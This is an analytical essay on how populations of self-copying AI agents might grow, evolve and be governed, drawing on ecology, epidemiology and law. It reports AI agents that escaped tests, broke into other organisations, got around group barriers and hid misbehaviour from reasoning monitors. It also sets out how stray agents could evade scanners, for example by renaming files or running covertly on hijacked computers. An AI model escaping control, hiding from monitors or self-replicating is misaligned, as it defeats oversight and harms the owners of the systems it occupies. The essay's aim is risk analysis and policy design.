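The man intended the harm, and the model amplified his ability to carry it out. Like the model in the attack on the water company, it did what he asked and stopped when he did. The autonomous hazard was the virus. The disaster, like the python invasion, was human-driven up to the release and largely autonomous afterwards, so it isn't useful to classify the whole of it as one or the other.

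The effects of AI coaching and contagion on the expected death toll can be measured separately. In the earlier germ example, AI coaching raised the number of successful attacks from 0.1 to 1 a decade. If each attack uses a non-contagious agent and kills 100 people, the expected toll rises from 10 to 100 deaths a decade. If each attack uses a contagious agent with a 5% chance of causing a pandemic that kills 17 million, the toll rises from 85,000 to 850,000. AI coaching multiplies expected deaths by ten with either agent, and switching from the non-contagious agent to the contagious one multiplies them by 8,500.

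AI could also affect the second number, by helping to turn a pathogen that does not spread between people into one that does. The AI would then have helped to create an autonomous hazard without being one itself. This could happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a vaccine researcher might use AI to design a virus for good reasons and then accidentally release it by dropping a vial.

The 2026 policy allows scientists to use software to design new forms of biological agents, unless a country or institution on the government's list of concerns is involved. Otherwise, the restrictions begin when a research proposal includes plans to make the agent.

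## Applying population biology to AI agents

Ecologists and epidemiologists both want to know whether each member of a population more than replaces itself. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask the same question about AI agents that break into computers to run more agents. They conclude that a small group of these agents could die out while a large one multiplies, even if no agent becomes more capable. If they are right, a company that tests a few agents could miss a danger that appears only when it runs thousands.

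### What counts as a member of the population

Crawley and Tanaka call each member of the population a unit, meaning a running AI system with its own model, tools, memory and budget that can help to add more units. Weights stored on a stolen server do not count until they are running, just as seeds in a packet do not count as part of a wild plant population. An agent and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system.

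Agents could increase their population by stealing the keys that give customers access to a commercial model, installing a freely downloadable model on a hacked computer, copying their own weights to an outside server, or recruiting agents that are already running. Recruitment enlarges the population, though it is not quite self-propagation because the recruits already existed. The population shrinks when an agent uses up its budget, loses access to its computer, or gets caught and shut down.

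### Why cooperation creates a threshold

The model divides time into rounds, each as long as a typical attempt to add units. It uses three quantities:

- q: the chance that one agent's attempt succeeds
- κ: how many units a success adds, on average, for each agent taking part
- μ: the fraction of the population that disappears in each round

If N agents all work alone, they add an average of κqN agents in a round and lose μN, so the population changes by N(κq − μ). It grows only if q is greater than μ/κ. For example, if each success adds one agent and a fifth of the agents disappear in every round, the population grows only if each agent has more than a 20% chance of success. An agent lasts 1/μ rounds on average, so its reproduction number is κq/μ. This doesn't depend on N, so ten thousand solitary agents with a 10% chance of success would dwindle at the same percentage rate as ten of them.

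Now suppose the agents work together on one break-in, and success lets each of them add κ units. The chance of success, p(N), can then rise with the number of agents, N. The population grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ, a threshold Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit.

To work out how quickly p(N) rises, they treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Searching one level deeper solves a fixed fraction of the cases that have so far failed, but it multiplies the work by the number of branches. They also assume that agents share the work perfectly, so that twice as many agents do twice as much useful searching. The chance of failure is then

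1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate that testers measured with N_ref agents, and β is the gain from collaboration. The gain can be very small. If β is 0.035, doubling the number of agents lowers the chance of failure by only about 2.4%. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time but would need a 20% success rate to sustain themselves. With β = 0.035, the critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. The table applies the same numbers to other population sizes, with κ = 1 and μ = 0.2.

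| Agents | Chance of success | Reproduction number | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.5 | −10% |
| 100 | 16% | 0.8 | −4% |
| 463 | 20% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 1.1 | +2% |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.4 | +8% |

Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932, he and a colleague reported that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. Animals that have trouble finding mates when there are few others around show the same pattern.

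In this example, growth above the threshold, which Crawley and Tanaka describe as a takeoff, would start slowly. A thousand agents would take about 23 rounds to double. That is more than three weeks if a round lasts a day, and less than half an hour if it lasts a minute.

The critical size is extremely sensitive to the inputs because the formula raises a ratio to the power of 1/β, which here is almost 29. Doubling β to 0.07 cuts the critical size from 463 to about 86, and improving the 16 agents' success rate from 10% to 15% cuts it to about 90. But if defenders remove 30% of the agents in each round instead of 20%, p_crit rises to 0.30 and the critical size rises to about 21,000. The formula is therefore a poor way to forecast a particular number, but it suggests that a modest improvement in either the agents or the defences could matter a great deal.

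### How much depends on the assumptions

Perfect sharing is the easiest assumption to doubt, since doubling the staff of a large organisation seldom doubles its output. Crawley and Tanaka tried three alternatives, keeping the other numbers in their example the same.

| How useful work changes as agents join | Populations that grow |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to their number | Above 463 |
| Rises more slowly (as N to the power 0.72) | Above about 1,714 |
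| Levels off, on a scale of 1,500 agents | Above about 550 |
| Peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls | Between about 761 and 2,610 |

Every row has a threshold, but there might not be one with a lower β. If useful work levels off and β is below about 0.026, populations of any size shrink.

The only public evidence on β for this kind of work comes from OpenAI, which has published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a benchmark in which they try to exploit known software flaws. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to these results at five levels of effort and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. Putting that range into their example moves the critical size from about 1,800 down to about 88. The evidence is thin because each fit rests on three data points and the benchmark does not test whether agents can add more agents.

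The model also assumes that the fraction of agents lost stays constant, but larger populations are probably easier to notice. At OpenAI in July, the agents' heavy activity caused the outage that brought in the security team. If the fraction lost rises with population size, p_crit rises too, and growth may stop or never begin. But a very large population might keep defenders so busy that they catch a smaller share of it. Crawley and Tanaka mention the first possibility as a natural extension of the model, but whether the fraction lost rises or falls with population size has to be measured.

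Resources are also limited, so κ can't stay constant. As vulnerable computers run out, κ falls and μ/κ rises. If κ halves to 0.5, the 10,000 agents in the first table need a 40% chance of success to maintain their numbers but have only 28%, so their population begins to shrink. A similar shortage limited recruitment for the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents on the message board soon joined and few were left to persuade.

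A less obvious problem is that the equation tracks the average population, while a joint attempt succeeds or fails for everyone at once. With 463 agents, κ at 1 and μ at 0.2, one attempt in five succeeds. The population grows by 80% after a success, net of losses, and shrinks by a fifth after a failure, so five rounds with one success leave about 340 agents. The average holds steady only because a few populations succeed several times in a row and grow very large. With these values of κ and μ, a population of fewer than about 7,800 agents would typically shrink. The gap between the average and the typical outcome is much smaller if each success adds only a few agents and losses are proportionally smaller.

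Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and say that it does not establish whether current populations are near a threshold. Their critical point of 463 agents comes from an illustration, so it does not show that the 1,200 agents at OpenAI were past the real one. The case against relying on small tests is stronger because it requires only that larger groups succeed more often and that losses do not rise enough to cancel the gain. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematical problem in September 2026, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks stop at groups of 16. Crawley and Tanaka want companies to close that gap by increasing numbers gradually and measuring as they go.

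### Populations that change as they grow

So far the agents' abilities have stayed fixed. Pests and pathogens are harder to predict because they evolve. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think AI systems may soon evolve too. Their paper *Evolvable AI* (2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

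Evolution among AI agents requires variation, inheritance and selection. Exact copies of one model don't vary, so the variation has to come from rewritten instructions, further training or saved notes. Inheritance means that new copies keep those changes. Selection happens if some versions end up with more copies than others for any reason, whether or not they aim to replicate.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a "breeder" scenario from an "ecosystem" scenario. In the breeder scenario, people decide which versions of an AI system to keep and control how they reproduce. Developers already do this when they generate many variants of a program and keep those that score best. In the ecosystem scenario, versions reproduce in an open environment, and those that are good at spreading become common. According to the paper, selfish replication then reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and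 deception, even in very simple systems. For example, parasitic programs evolved in Tierra, a simulation in which small programs compete for memory and processing time.

#### Why imperfect control favours escape

The paper's most practical warning is that attempts to remove an evolving population can favor the members that are hardest to remove. Suppose that 1,000 stray agents are running and ten of them have started renaming their files, which usually hides them from a scanner. In each round, the scanner removes 90% of the ordinary agents but only 10% of the renamers, and the survivors then make enough copies to replace the losses. The renamers' share of the population grows from 1% to 8% after one round, 45% after two and 88% after three. By then the scanner, which at first removed about nine in ten agents, misses most of them. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way.

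Only a perfect scanner would avoid the problem entirely, but some imperfect controls avoid most of it. Renamers become more common because the scanner removes them less often than other agents. If engineers instead cut the power to half the computers at random, renamers survive no more often than the others, and their share stays at 1%. A defence that does not depend on recognising the agents may therefore last longer than one that does, provided that no agent can learn to predict it.

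Breeders can also select for evasion. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers penalised models whenever their written reasoning revealed misbehaviour. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

#### Why general AI is not necessary

None of this requires an AI system as clever as a person. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The virus has no intelligence, yet it manipulates the mammals it infects. The institute adds that a population of AI systems would compete with people for shared resources as it grew. Stray agents could fill hospital servers without any of them understanding what a hospital is. They would still need to be good enough at breaking into or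 renting computers, since agents that can do neither leave no copies.

#### Whether AI is domesticated

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, agrees that blind evolution would be dangerous but denies that it is close. In his view, today's AI systems resemble farm animals, because companies, regulators and customers all favour helpful and obedient models, and developers retrain those that misbehave. He says the same of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own programs, because people chose the coding tests that determine which versions survive.

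Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that developers breed AI for intelligence, which might help it outwit them, whereas farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk or wool, which don't. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can act only on a chessboard, so the example is weak evidence about agents with passwords and an internet connection.

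Boudry also argues that AI systems would acquire a drive for dominance only through deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. He may be right, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need such a drive, and OpenAI's ordinary training had probably encouraged their habit of getting around restrictions. A careful breeder can thus produce a harmful trait by rewarding slightly the wrong thing. Boudry is more convincing about reproduction, since OpenAI, not the agents, started all 1,200 runs.

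In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that testers can judge complex systems only by their behavior, which leaves room for rare disasters that no test reveals. They also cite self-replication studies as evidence that the ecosystem scenario is within reach, but they overstate how strongly the studies support this. In one study they describe as "unauthorized self-copying", researchers had told the agents to break in and copy a model. Still, a population can evolve even if people released it, and Boudry himself thinks somebody will probably release self-replicating AI at some point, by accident or on purpose.

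He doubts that it would be a catastrophe. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without either side winning for good. That seems the most likely outcome for a population of modest ability. It could still be expensive, as NotPetya was even though it couldn't adapt at all.

### Comparing AI agents with invaders, stage by stage

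#### Arrival

AI agents can cross the early barriers to an invasion much more easily than plants or animals. A python has to be shipped to Florida, but anyone with a fast connection can download a capable model within hours. The initial population can also be far larger than a few escaped pets. A company can start 10,000 agents in an afternoon, so an escaped AI population might begin above its critical size.

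Those agents would start in something like captivity, on computers that the company owns and can turn off. Whether they get out depends on isolation and monitoring, and the incidents of 2026 give little reason to assume that either always works.

#### Establishment

The comparison between AI agents and invasive species is weakest at the stage where an invasion becomes self-sustaining. Wild pythons feed themselves, but an AI agent needs chips, electricity, cooling and repairs, all of which people control. In that respect it is more like the budgerigars on Tresco, which depended on people for food.

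Lo and Zhao used a mathematical model of human and AI populations to study how this dependence might affect both. Copies of one AI system often share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable many of them, and people then decide which to restore. If people mostly restore the systems that have helped them, helpful systems do better in the long run, even though helping uses resources they could have used to copy themselves. If AI cannot restore itself, a decline in the human population also weakens AI. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, an AI population that cannot restore itself never drives humans to extinction.

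That result supports the view that AI's dependence on people offers some protection, but only if people can tell helpful systems from harmful ones. If they are wrong too often, selection favours no helpfulness at all. The advantage of being helpful also disappears if AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves, or so numerous that human help is spread too thinly to matter. Even if human numbers stay above the model's minimum, people could still suffer lesser harms, such as a month of disrupted hospitals.

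A bigger weakness is that people can support a population without knowing it. Criminals already secretly use other people's computers to produce cryptocurrency ("cryptojacking") while the owners pay for the electricity. Crawley and Tanaka regard this as a precedent for AI agents. For example, an agent could install a downloadable model on the powerful computer that a small architecture firm uses to render buildings, and run only at night. If the computer became unreliable, the firm would pay a technician to repair it and restore everything from a backup, including the agent. The firm would have provided chips, power and maintenance without anyone there making a decision about AI.

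Who could cut off a new agent depends on how the population obtained it:

| Source of the new agent | Who could stop it | What might prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen key to a commercial model | The company running the model | The use may look like a customer's |
| A downloadable model on a hacked computer | The computer's owner | The owner may not notice |
| The agents' own weights on an outside server | Whoever runs the server | The model's developer has lost control of that copy |
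| Agents that were already running | The people operating them | They may trust their own agents |

Commercial models are the easiest to deal with, because one company can cancel an agent's API key or withdraw the model everywhere. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A developer can release a safer version, but the old copies will keep working. Agents using such a model would still need machines powerful enough to run it, though this will limit them less if smaller models keep improving.

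So dependence on people makes it much harder for AI agents to establish themselves than it was for pythons, but only where somebody is paying attention. μ should be estimated from how quickly owners actually find intruders, not from their ability to unplug a machine.

#### Spread

Once established, a population of AI agents could adapt faster than any animal. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways of adapting to a changed environment. With natural selection alone, adaptation can take a very long time if the individuals with the right behaviour are rare at first, because their descendants have to displace everyone else's. This delay disappears if individuals can learn and pass on what they learn. Agents that also generate and test several versions of themselves adapt faster still, if they learn well enough.

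In the scanner example, renamers took three rounds to grow from 1% of the population to 88%. If one renamer could post its trick where other agents would read it, nearly all of them might adopt it in a single round. A python in the Everglades that learns to avoid a trap can't pass that knowledge on to other pythons.

Experiments with current agents suggest that this advantage is real but inconsistent. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread easily between teammates but much less easily through notes left for a new agent. Sharing can also spread mistakes. Lo and Zhao show that if agents judge their changes against the wrong target, searching through more versions only leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner. The OpenAI agents similarly wasted days on a check that did not exist.

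Copies of the same model also tend to share the same flaws, so a defence that stops one may stop them all, as a single blight can destroy a field of identical potatoes. Engineers can also patch the computers that agents exploit, quickly removing the resources the agents need to spread. Both of these advantages for defenders shrink as agents use more varied methods, as Guan and colleagues' worm did.

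#### Scoring the danger in advance

The methods for screening plants and fish depend on a long record of past invasions, and AI agents have no comparable record. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that they are predicting a takeoff before anyone has observed one. Until there are some cases, nobody can estimate the base rate or how often a given score would be right.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking an AI system for five properties:

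- whether it can start new instances by itself
- whether changes to its instructions, memory or tools persist
- whether it has ways of producing variants
- whether anything, such as a reward or the need to avoid detection, favours some variants over others
- what it can reach, from web browsers to cloud computers and robots

The list is sensible and covers the whole system, not just the model. But Rana and Singh acknowledge that regulators still lack measurable thresholds. An assessor could check off all five items for an office assistant that saves notes and opens extra copies of itself on busy days, and still have no data to distinguish it from a serious threat.

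Computer worms are the nearest thing to a historical record, but most followed fixed instructions, so they are a poor guide to agents that change their methods.

Experiments could fill part of the gap. Guan and colleagues released their worm on the same isolated network 15 times, whereas ecologists cannot rerun the python invasion of Florida. Researchers could measure κ, μ and β by running similar trials with larger groups and better-defended machines. The results would go out of date quickly, however, because developers replace their models every few months, while a fish species changes little over decades. Even a modest improvement in a model can lower the critical size sharply.

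## What each kind of hazard requires of law and safeguards

Governments and companies have to choose safeguards before anyone knows how many AI agents a population would need to sustain itself. Stopping the person using an AI or protecting the target may be enough when the AI amplifies a human threat. If the AI is an autonomous source of harm, somebody also has to deal with the AI itself.

### Acting on people and acting on the hazard

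Identity checks, a model trained to refuse to plan attacks, and the prospect of prison might each have prevented the attack on the water company. The company could also have repaired its control software so that even a well-planned attack would fail.

The hospital needed the measures that ecologists use against invasive species: assessment before release, containment, early detection and eradication. It could have tested the agent on dummy records, given it narrow permissions, set an alarm for the use of borrowed passwords and kept a reliable way to shut it down.

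| Safeguard | Against a person using AI | Against a system that directs or spreads itself |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity checks | Keep some criminals out | Do little if the customer is honest |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Stops requests the model recognises | Does little if nobody made such a request |
| Punishment | Deters or removes the offender | May make owners careful, but stops no running copies |
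| Testing before release | Shows how much a model could help an attacker | Shows whether it takes harmful steps unasked or can copy itself |
| Isolation and narrow permissions | Limit what a customer can do with an agent | Keep the system away from other machines |
| Monitoring and shutdown | End one offender's access | Work well early and badly once there are many copies |
| Stronger defences at the target | Make attacks fail | Make break-ins fail and lower the reproduction number |

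Stronger defences reduce both kinds of hazard, and they can be especially effective against self-propagation. If engineers patch half of the vulnerable machines on a network, a criminal has half as many targets. The same patching could cut a self-copying program's reproduction number from, say, 1.8 to 0.9, so each release would produce about ten copies on average and then die out. Securing a model's weights hinders both thieves and a model that tries to copy itself.

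Other measures reduce one hazard but can increase the other. Testers often switch off a model's refusals to find out how much it could help an attacker, as OpenAI did before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A thorough test for misuse can therefore make an escape more likely, so it needs better isolation than an ordinary test. A company can keep a powerful model away from criminals by using it only in-house, but it may then run thousands of copies that no outsider can see.

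Training a model to guard against one hazard can also worsen the other. A model trained to resist plausible stories from users might also resist an engineer's instruction to stop. Engineers can avoid this conflict by putting the off switch outside the model, for example in the system that issues its passwords.

Safeguards against both kinds of hazard also draw on the same limited staff, so time spent on criminals' use of chatbots leaves less for agents that escape. The European Union's unit for evaluating AI models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe reports that 40 of the 140 staff at the EU's AI Office work on AI safety.

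### Laws about things that escape or reproduce

The law has long regulated hazards that have no intentions. In the 1860s John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They failed to seal old shafts under the site, and the water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but the courts made him pay. The judge Colin Blackburn wrote that a person who brings onto his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at his peril. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords agreed, although it limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land. Lawyers call this strict liability, which means the victim does not have to prove fault.

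Unlike escaped water, genetically modified organisms can multiply, and lawmakers took this into account. The Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 treaty on moving such organisms across borders, defines a living organism as a biological entity "capable of transferring or replicating genetic material". An exporter generally needs the importing country's agreement before the first shipment of a modified organism intended for release into the environment. Modified grain for food goes through a lighter procedure, and flour milled from it does not count as a living organism under the treaty.

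EU Directive 2001/18/EC is more explicit about why releases are regulated. Organisms released in large or small numbers "may reproduce in the environment and cross national frontiers", and the effects may be irreversible. The directive therefore requires scientists to proceed step by step, relaxing containment and enlarging a release only if the results of the previous step justify it. A separate 2009 directive covers modified microbes inside laboratories, so EU law applies to a microbe both before and after it leaves the lab.

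The US Lacey Act of 1900 originally banned trading illegally killed wildlife across state lines. It now also lets the Fish and Wildlife Service prohibit importing "injurious" species without a permit. Its main weakness is that officials must list each species, and they listed the Burmese python decades after it had established itself. In 2022 the House of Representatives proposed emergency import bans of up to three years, but the proposal did not become law. A federal appeals court also ruled in 2017 that the Act does not let the agency ban transport of listed species between the mainland states.

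These laws cover hazards such as reservoirs and pythons without requiring anyone to determine the hazard's intentions. Lawmakers could treat AI the same way, but they could not borrow the Cartagena definition unchanged, because anyone can copy any program and plenty of harmless software starts extra copies of itself when demand rises. A more useful legal trigger would be a system's ability to set up working copies of itself on machines that its operator does not control.

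### Loss of control in European and Californian rules

Some AI rules already cover both kinds of hazard. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. Three mostly concern what people do with AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The fourth is loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code lists self-replication as a possible source of this risk.

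California's SB 53, also from 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
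- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user"

The first describes an amplifier, and the other two describe a system that acts without human direction. The law therefore covers both accounts of AI risk, and it doesn't require proof that the model had a goal.

SB 53 is less well suited to self-propagation. It applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Qwen3.6 27B, the small model that copied itself from Canada to India in Palisade's demonstration, almost certainly falls far below that threshold. Large models are the most likely to help someone make a weapon, but small ones can run on many more machines. Lawyers might well also argue over the words "single incident" if a worm did $10,000 of damage at each of 200,000 firms, since that could count as one incident or 200,000.

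### Whether European law reaches a model in testing

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and by October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that had broken into other organisations. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In its first requests to leading developers, the office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

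*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The companies have a serious legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape from a test meant it had been put into service. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, who calls the Act "product legislation". Its main concepts concern putting things on the market, which nobody did with the escaped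 models.

Officials reply that the exemption ends when the model gets out. One told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could once an escaped model affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) treats the Hugging Face incident as reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The Commission's case is probably stronger because about 5% of the agents in that incident ran on a model already on sale. The Act would be harder to apply to an escape that involved only unreleased models.

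The comparison with a virus supports more regulation than the official described. Governments inspect laboratories before anything escapes, because fining a laboratory afterwards doesn't contain the virus. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. If so, a company must assess the risk of escape before it begins a test, and Stanciuc reports that the Commission may treat the incidents as failures to assess that risk. But if the Scannell reading is correct, Europe has rules for AI products but none for AI laboratories, and it could fill that gap with a law similar to its directive on microbes.

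Even a clear legal duty would depend on somebody noticing the escape and reporting it. According to Soares, OpenAI's models got out of a test in May 2026 and reached RubyGems, a software distribution service, and OpenAI did not file the report that the Act required. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure tool that lets people who work with AI developers report possible violations.

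### Licences, tags and bounties

*Python Hunting*, by the Florida lawyers Stone and Stone, borrows from ecology more literally than any other proposal. It calls for rules for robots, vehicles and drones that keep running after their owners abandon them, such as a self-driving taxi that goes on collecting fares and paying for its own electricity.

Under their scheme, a government would license the people who invent, make and own risky machines, approve each design and tag each machine. It might require a kill switch or parts that wear out. The owner would pay a fee based on how hard the machine would be to find and destroy, and would get some or all of it back after disposing of the machine properly. A regulator could check that the owner was still in control by requiring them to give the machine an instruction. If the machine did not obey in time, the regulator could declare it abandoned,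 and whoever captured it would collect the fee.

Florida's python programme also pays for captures. Approved hunters earn an hourly wage plus $50 for a snake over four feet long, with more for each extra foot, and $200 for an active nest. Taxpayers bear the cost because the original owners never had to pay into a fund. Stone and Stone's deposit would make machine owners pay into one. It would also discourage a common fraud, in which people breed pests to collect the bounty, because each registered machine would earn only one payout.

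The scheme suits a delivery robot much better than an AI agent that copies itself. A copy could delete its tag, and capturing one would achieve little while others were still running. The deposit would also be too small. If one agent has doubled ten times and removing each copy costs $500, removing them all costs about $512,000, and the total keeps rising until somebody finds every copy.

The regular check on control is the part most worth adapting for software. A cloud company could give agents passwords that expire every few hours unless a responsible person renews them. A forgotten agent would then lose its access without anyone having to find it. This wouldn't stop agents on stolen computers, but it would leave fewer unattended agents that might move onto them.

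When Stone and Stone completed their article in September 2025, they accepted that abandoned AI was not yet causing noticeable problems. They worried more about starting too late than too early, and the python's history supports that concern. Still, licensing every inventor would be a heavy burden, and it would not reach someone who downloads a model and modifies it at home.

### Increasing the number of agents gradually

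Crawley and Tanaka propose something closer to the EU's step-by-step rule for genetically modified organisms. A company would increase the number of agents in stages and measure at each stage how much better the larger group is at getting into computers and running more agents. It would estimate the critical population size, stay below it, and repeat the process for each new generation of models. Outside overseers would see the results.

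The proposal addresses something that limits on individual models miss, but the measurements would be difficult. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed in 10% of their joint attempts, and 32 agents would succeed in about 12%. A company would need about 3,300 attempts by each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. If it went straight from 16 agents to 1,024, the success rate would rise to 22%, and about 140 attempts by each group would be enough. But 1,024 is more than twice the critical size in the example, so an escape from that test would be much more dangerous.

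Testers therefore learn faster from large steps than from small, safe ones, but large steps need excellent isolation. Testers could make fewer attempts by fitting one curve to results from several group sizes. Crawley and Tanaka admit that testing large populations on hard tasks is expensive, but they want companies to do it in controlled environments before deploying that many agents.

Since the threshold comes from cooperation, it makes more sense for a regulator to limit how many agents can exchange messages than to cap each company's total. A company cap would miss agents from different companies that work together, and it would restrict harmless agents that never communicate. In the example, 10,000 agents working together would multiply, but splitting them into 100 separate groups of 100 would keep every group below the critical size. However, OpenAI's agents got around such a separation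 in July, so the barriers between groups would need testing too.

### Cost and false alarms

Many experts doubt that strict rules are worth attempting. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports how 24 American specialists rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. They were not very optimistic about any of the measures, but they rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks highest. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and restrictions on who may develop or use AI lowest.

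The study is more useful for predicting what governments are likely to adopt than for judging what would work. The specialists judged feasibility as well as desirability, so they may have rated an effective measure lower because they thought Congress would never pass it. They also answered in January and February 2025, more than a year before agents began breaking out of test environments. Their preference for disclosure still makes sense, because incident reports help with both amplifiers and autonomous hazards.

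False alarms are a problem for monitoring as well as for screening. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day and ten of them are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise about 1,009 alarms a day, of which nine are real. Staff who find only one real problem in about a hundred alarms may soon stop looking carefully.

The response to an alarm should depend on how reliable the alarm is. If the monitor automatically pauses a task for a few minutes while a second system checks it, a thousand false alarms do very little harm. Calling an engineer, or withdrawing a model from every customer, needs stronger evidence. An alarm that suggests an agent is copying itself deserves a quicker response than one about a rude email, because delay would do much more harm.

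Whether a company finds a safeguard worth its cost also depends on how much of the harm it would have to pay for. Suppose good isolation costs a company $20 million a year and an escape would do $1 billion of damage, mostly to other people. Isolation is worthwhile for society if it lowers the yearly chance of an escape by more than two percentage points. If the company would bear only $100 million of the damage, isolation saves it money only if the chance falls by more than 20 points. Making the company liable for all the damage would lower its threshold to two points as well.

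### Who answers for a machine that acts by itself

Some people reasonably worry that calling an AI system an agent gives its makers an excuse. Stone and Stone cite the legal scholar Roger Michalski, who suggests that the law may come to treat robots like corporations, with liability separate from that of their owners. Gori told Soares that under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control without the manufacturer's consent. Gori asks whether an AI company should only have to say that it didn't want this to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it.

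Strict liability largely removes the excuse that the defendant did not direct the harm. In 1957 an English court held a circus liable after a small dog frightened one of its elephants, which knocked over a booth and injured a performer inside. The judge accepted that the elephant was tame, about as dangerous as a cow, and that the dog had provoked it. The circus was still liable because elephants belong to a dangerous species, and their keeper is responsible for the harm they do even without having directed it.

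England's Animals Act 1971 also covers escapes and abandonment. Someone who loses or abandons a dangerous animal remains its keeper until another person takes it over. Under a similar rule for AI, proof that a system had acted by itself would not help the company that let it out, and might even hurt its case, since a system that finds its own way around barriers is more like a dangerous animal, such as an elephant, than a domestic one, such as a cow. Stone and Stone suggest strict liability for the most dangerous kinds of AI and a gentler standard for the rest, as the law in some places treats pet dogs.

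Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

Hacking laws fit less well because they usually require intent. To convict Robert Morris over his worm, prosecutors had to prove that he meant to enter computers without permission, though not that he meant to damage them. Nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law anyway. The company calls the suit completely without merit.

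Strict liability also has gaps. *Rylands v Fletcher* protects neighbouring land, so courts could not easily apply it to software. Judges also limit which losses claimants can recover. In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), cattle auctioneers sued over a virus that had allegedly escaped from the institute and closed their markets. They lost because they owned neither the cattle nor any land that the virus reached. A shop that loses a week's trade because an AI agent has disabled its bank might have the same difficulty.

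A bankrupt company also cannot pay its victims in full. If a firm worth $1 billion causes $10 billion of damage, about as much as NotPetya caused, its victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses. Before the accident, the firm also has little financial reason to worry about the rest. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would have money at stake and could refuse to cover a company with poor isolation. But somebody who anonymously releases a downloaded model will not buy insurance, and victims may never find out whom to sue.
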